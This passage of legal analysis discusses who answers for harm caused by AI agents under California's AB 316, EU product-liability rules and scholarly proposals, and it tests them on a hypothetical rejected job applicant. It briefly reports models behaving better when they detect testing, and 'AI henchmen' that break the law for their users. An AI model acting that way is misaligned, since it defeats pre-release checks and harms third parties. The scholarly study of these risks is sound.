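Nannini and colleagues think companies can apply the AI Act's existing roles to agents without adding a new one. Some legislatures have made specific fixes, such as clauses that treat a program's output as an official's decision. California has left the roles unchanged but removed one defense, while the EU has made software makers liable for defects even when nobody was careless. Some American scholars want courts to judge the people behind an agent by objective standards, and others want to place legal duties on the agent itself.

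### California's ban on blaming the AI

The nonprofit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion relies on California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The European Parliament's 2020 draft would have barred operators from making much the same argument. California's definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy, so it includes simple chatbots as well as agents.

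Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Her first version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), mentioned only defendants who "developed or used" AI. The word "modified" was added later, which makes clear that the bill also covers a company that adapts someone else's model.

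These verbs are easier to satisfy than the AI Act's definitions, because nobody has to ask whether a retailer used an agent "under its authority" or whose trademark the agent carries. But, as in the suit against OpenAI, the claimant still has to prove every element of a claim under some other law, such as negligence. Defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Senate clarified this in amendments of 2 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

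A vendor that may not argue that the agent acted by itself can therefore make nearly the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Abungu argues that courts would misallocate responsibility if they accepted this merely because the path to the harm was novel, complex or obscure. The Law Commission took a similar view of its household robot, whose makers needed to foresee only that it might hurt a child, not how. The new section will have some effect if Californian courts also consider whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but very little if they require defendants to have foreseen an agent's particular steps.

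The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted" and says some AI developers had tried the defence it removes. The defence may already have been weak, since Air Canada tried a version of it and lost before a tribunal that had no such statute to apply. A clear ban still saves claimants the cost of answering it.

The suit against OpenAI is only about two months old, and it isn't clear whether any court has interpreted the section yet.

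### Liability without fault for software makers

The EU has gone further for certain kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, which made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they had not been careless. The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service later than 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Agents released earlier remain under the old rules, perhaps until an update changes them enough to make them new products.

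The new directive treats software as a product, which settles an old dispute. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers. A company therefore can't avoid the directive by offering its agent as an online service instead of selling a copy. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

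The directive still uses a role term, "manufacturer", with a status condition and a function condition. A manufacturer is a natural or legal person who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. According to the recitals, this includes the provider of an AI system under the AI Act. But a victim depends less on this definition than someone relying on the AI Act depends on that law's definitions, because the directive also makes other parties liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and if there is neither, sometimes the company that stores and ships the product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then makes it available takes on the manufacturer's liability.

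The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. When judging whether an AI agent was defective, a court must consider its ability to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias saw unpredictability as a reason not to hold the maker responsible, but under the directive it is a risk the maker chose to create. A manufacturer may still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence.

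The directive's weakness is the short list of harms it covers: death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, which are the harms an office agent is most likely to cause, don't trigger liability by themselves. For example, a tenant whom an agent wrongly turns down doesn't have a good case under the directive.

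Its defenders can reply that product liability was never meant to cover every wrong. National laws on fault deal with the rest, and the Commission had proposed a second directive to make those laws easier to use in cases involving AI.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have helped people bring claims under their own country's law, without creating a new ground of liability. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists its main features as lighter evidence requirements, a power for courts to request evidence from AI providers, and a presumption of causation under certain conditions. The directive would also have helped people who faced discrimination by an AI system in recruitment, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive*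 (2025).

In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI. But Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Some other members of Parliament and some governments resisted the withdrawal, as Kroet (2025) reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

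Both sides appealed to the need for uniform rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to different rules in different member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in Parliament, said that Europe needed it to prevent such differences, as reported in HR Policy Global's *EU: Commission pulls AI Liability Directive*. Voss seems closer to the truth, since without a directive each country applies its own rules on fault and proof. Virkkunen has a point that each country can write a directive into its own law differently, but this is a better argument for a regulation, which applies directly everywhere, than for having no common rule.

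The Commission promised to consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*.

### Judging people by what was reasonable

Some laws depend on what somebody knew or intended, and neither California's ban nor the EU's directive deals with these. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs do not have intentions the way people do, so a rule that requires intention could protect whoever uses the programs.

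They propose that courts presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule would require a human to have acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, courts should instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. If the law already sets a higher standard, as it does for trustees and others who must put a client's interests first, they would apply that standard in full when an AI agent does the work.

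Ayres and Balkin justify this by arguing that tests of intention exist mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who sent threatening messages had some awareness of how threatening they were, because people might otherwise censor their own lawful speech for fear of prosecution. An AI program has no freedom to protect and doesn't hold back out of fear, so they see no reason to let its users benefit from such a test.

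They also hold that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. On this view, the property firm whose agent sent a demolition crew to the wrong address should pay for the wall, as it would if a clerk had made the mistake. This would close the gap in vicarious liability that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement leaves open.

One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is a language model that invents crimes when someone asks what a named person has done. They compare the model to a defective product rather than a careless journalist. Instead of asking whether it was malicious, they ask whether its designers chose training material carefully, tested the model, installed filters and kept them up to date. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each company's duty depends on its part in the process. A court would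 still have to work out who did what, but it wouldn't first have to fit each company into a statutory definition.

A critic could answer that the people who answer for the software can lose their freedom, even though the software cannot. If a director can go to prison because an AI sales agent told investors a lie that nobody at the company knew about, the law no longer requires the guilty mind that usually justifies prison. Ayres and Balkin can reply that the company chose to use a risky technology and kept the profits. They also still take human intentions into account where there are any, so ordinary defamation law, with some adjustments, governs a person who publishes what a model wrote. Their reply works well for compensation and most fines, but it is much weaker for prison sentences, where a legislature would do better to create a separate and lesser offence of careless deployment.

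In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the agent's own conduct should matter more. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Like Ayres and Balkin, they want the law to attribute that conduct to people, which they think achieves what supporters of AI personhood want without making the AI a person. Their approach is less predictable than a general presumption, but it would let a court treat a planned deception differently from a mistake.

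### What agency theory can't supply

If people are to answer for their AI agents, the law on human agents is an obvious source of rules. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) combines that law with the economics of delegation, which studies what goes wrong when one person relies on another to do a job. He uses agency law "as an *analytic lens*" and takes no position on whether courts should apply it to software.

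His opening example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent will learn things the user doesn't know, and the instruction hardly limits what it may do. It may also fail to act in the user's best interests or pass work to other agents. The common law is fairly strict about such delegation. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or if an emergency arises and they can't reach the principal. If its designers had made the recruiting agent follow that rule, the agent would have called the background-check firm only if something the retailer had said or done suggested this was acceptable.

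Kolt focuses more on where the old remedies fail. Principals control human agents with pay, supervision and the threat of penalties. A bonus has no effect on software that doesn't seek money, and an agent that did seek it would have a conflict of interest with its user. A bonus also wouldn't fix the many failures that come from an AI agent's lack of competence. People can't closely supervise something that works much faster than they do, and an AI system that monitors other AI systems may fail in the same ways. It is also unclear how anyone could fine or shame a program.

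Kolt concludes that governing agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure. He wants designers to consider the interests of people other than the user, and companies to reveal more about how their agents are built and used. He also wants rules that divide liability among those who design, run and use an agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) objects that he doesn't explain how to build these ideals into an agent, and proposes using agency law to guide model training instead. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also treats agency law as a list of harms to avoid rather than rules to apply directly.

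*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out another limitation, which matters more for European readers. This whole approach relies on the common law and leaves out other legal systems, including the civil law of most EU countries. Kolt's diagnosis still applies in those systems, since a German company has the same problem supervising a fast agent as a Californian one, but the rules he borrows are harder to apply there.

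### Duties for the agent, without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would make the agent itself subject to the law. It argues that agents able to do anything an expert human can do at a computer should refuse illegal instructions, at least where the stakes are high. It contrasts these law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law whenever it seems worth the risk.

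The law would treat such an agent as a "legal actor", recognising that the agent itself acts and imposing duties on it, but wouldn't have to give it any rights. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law can separate rights from duties, because it already protects young children, people in comas and some rivers without expecting them to obey it. They acknowledge that the main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They argue that the agent should have duties because it can read a law, reason about it and change its behaviour. They write that we don't blame a knife for a stabbing, but that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

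If the law placed duties on AI agents, humans would still face the consequences when an agent broke them. Legislators could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or make anyone who deploys an agent strictly liable if it doesn't. For the riskiest uses, an agent would have to pass a test before anyone could deploy it. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for such duties is strongest in government, because immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits and agents may replace human officials who might have refused an unlawful order. They are less sure about private business, and about which laws an agent should have to follow.

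The proposal also suggests several ways to handle laws that require knowledge or intention. Courts could treat an agent as knowing any information put into it. They could also look at the working notes it produced, though these don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. On either approach, the café's agent would count as knowing that the espresso machine's price was a mistake. Legislators could also write separate offences for AI agents with no mental element. An agent would then break the rule against false statements to investors by making one when a reasonable person would have expected harm.

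*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a recurring worry at the August 2025 workshop in Cambridge that placing duties on the agent itself would draw attention away from developers. The original article's reply is that the agent's duties define what its developers and users must ensure. Without them, a company could replace an employee who must obey the law with software that has no such obligation. That reply is fair as long as the statute also specifies which company must ensure what, since duties on agents alone would leave the 370 applicants no better off.

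Others at the workshop thought the proposal didn't go far enough, because a court might have to give an agent some rights, such as to a lawyer or an appeal, to decide fairly whether it had broken the law. The organisers accept that this "seems correct" but expect the agent to need far fewer rights than most legal persons have. Their concession weakens the claim that an agent can have duties without rights, although a developer defending its own product in court could probably make most of the arguments the agent's lawyer would.

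Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal part workable but doubts that anyone can reliably build an agent that follows the law. She cites experiments in which models behaved better because they detected that they were being tested. An agent could therefore pass a legal test before release and break the law afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents won't follow the law by default, but see this as a reason for more research and for testing agents before they do sensitive work. Hernandez Delgado would add monitoring after release, with the power to restrict what the agent can do. Without such monitoring, a certificate could make matters worse, because a company could cite it in its defence when its agent breaks the law.

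### The earlier case for legal agents and persons

Chopra and White defended a more ambitious version of this idea in 2011. They wanted courts to apply agency rules to software, and argued that the law could eventually recognise sufficiently capable programs as persons. In their view, the law recognises new entities when doing so helps it work in changed social conditions. They thought it mattered less whether a program "really" has a mind than whether describing it as having beliefs and goals reliably predicts what it will do. They also foresaw programs with a strong built-in motivation to obey the law, an idea that O'Keefe and colleagues adopt without treating the programs as legal persons.

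Kolt quotes an objection to agency rules from Simon Chesterman, another legal scholar. A principal isn't normally liable for what an agent does beyond its authority, so agency "ceases to be useful" at the point where an AI system's autonomy causes the most trouble. That would leave only the software to answer for the unauthorised act. Chopra and White could reply that a program with its own assets could pay, but a company with a risky agent would have a strong incentive to give it as little as possible.

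Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that for two thousand years non-human persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this arrangement, because they act without any legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human in charge. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that enforcement matters more than status. This seems right, because if a human officeholder has to answer for the AI person anyway, the law could name the officeholder directly.

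### What it could mean to punish software

Hernandez Delgado shows that a legal system can sanction something that isn't a person. Spanish law recognises "entities without legal personhood", such as investment funds and the communities of owners who share an apartment building. Each has its own tax number, can hold separate assets, and can be sued or fined in its own name. English law treats authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, in a broadly similar way, although a manager or trustee acts for them.

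Applied to AI agents, this would allow several kinds of sanction:

- a fine or an award of damages, payable from money that somebody has set aside for the agent, such as part of its revenue or a prepaid budget for computing power;
- suspension of the digital keys the agent needs to operate;
- withdrawal of its licence to use computing power;
- outside administration, or further safety tests before anyone may use it again.

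The fine would compensate victims but would hardly punish the agent, for the reasons Kolt gives. Whoever provided the money would bear the loss. In practice the fine would resemble compulsory insurance, which a legislature could require without treating the agent as an actor.

Suspension makes more sense because it stops the harm, but a regulator would have to decide what to suspend. Switching off one copy of an agent achieves little if a thousand identical copies are still running, while withdrawing the underlying model would punish every customer who had used it properly. Retraining the model might be called rehabilitation, but the order to retrain would be addressed to the developer.

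### The states that rule out AI personhood

The four American states that ban AI personhood do so in different ways. Idaho's 2022 law bars granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. In 2023, North Dakota excluded AI from the general definition of "person" in its code.

These laws would block the kind of person Chopra and White imagined, but it is less clear whether they would block a "legal actor". Utah defines legal personhood in terms of rights *and* obligations, so a statute that gave an agent only obligations might not conflict with the ban. In North Dakota, a duty that applies to any "person" wouldn't cover an AI agent, but the legislature could write a duty that names AI agents. These laws are also ordinary statutes, so a later legislature could repeal or override them.

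### What a rejected applicant could do

Suppose one of the recruiting agent's criteria marked people down for career breaks, so the agent rejected more women than men. A woman among the 370 wants compensation. Her position would vary a good deal depending on which proposal applied where she lives.

| Proposal | Whom she could sue | What she would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | The retailer, and possibly the vendor | A complete claim under another law, such as discrimination |
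| Product Liability Directive | The vendor, as manufacturer | A defect that caused a listed kind of damage, which a lost job isn't |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | The retailer or the vendor | Fault under national law, with help on evidence and causation |
| Objective standards | The retailer, and the vendor for its design | That they failed to take reasonable care, or that the effect on women was foreseeable |
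| Law-Following AI | Whichever company had to ensure that the agent obeyed the law | That the agent broke a law it had to follow, and perhaps that its design was to blame |

AB 316 would stop the retailer from arguing that the agent wrote the criteria by itself. She would probably have won this point anyway, because a disparate impact claim doesn't depend on intent. To sue the vendor, she would need a theory like the one in *Mobley v. Workday*, that the employer had delegated part of its hiring to the vendor.

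The Product Liability Directive gives her almost nothing. If the rejection had caused a medically recognised psychological illness, she could try to argue that a defective agent had injured her, but few applicants could prove that a single rejection had made them ill. She would also have no claim against the retailer under the directive unless it had put its own brand on the agent and so become a manufacturer.

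Ayres and Balkin's presumption that an agent intends what is foreseeable would change the most. If courts adopted it, the rejected applicant might be able to sue for intentional discrimination, the kind of claim the judge dismissed in *Mobley*. This would treat the software more harshly than a human recruiter. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that Massachusetts had not intentionally discriminated against women by preferring veterans for public jobs, even though it could easily foresee that this would disadvantage them. An employer might reasonably ask why the same criterion should count as deliberate only when a machine wrote it. Ayres and Balkin's requirement of reasonable care is easier to defend, because the retailer and the vendor could both have tested the criteria for unequal effects before rejecting anyone.

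Under the Law-Following AI proposal, she might never need to sue, because a properly designed agent would have refused to use the criterion. But the agent would first have to notice the problem, which isn't obvious from the words "career break" and may require comparing results for hundreds of people. If it failed to notice, the outcome would depend largely on how legislators had written the duty. Even under strict liability for deploying an agent that isn't law-following, one unlawful criterion might not prove that this agent was badly designed, because O'Keefe and colleagues expect even well-designed agents to break the law occasionally. "Law-Following AI" also gives priority to criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and doesn't say whether an office agent should have to follow employment law.

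Whichever law she relies on, she first has to find out that career breaks counted against her. In the EU she can ask the retailer for her own data and an explanation of the decision, but she won't learn how the agent treated the other 399 applicants, which she needs to know to show that women did worse. The withdrawn directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers. An American applicant can usually get such figures from the other side before trial, if the court doesn't dismiss her case first.
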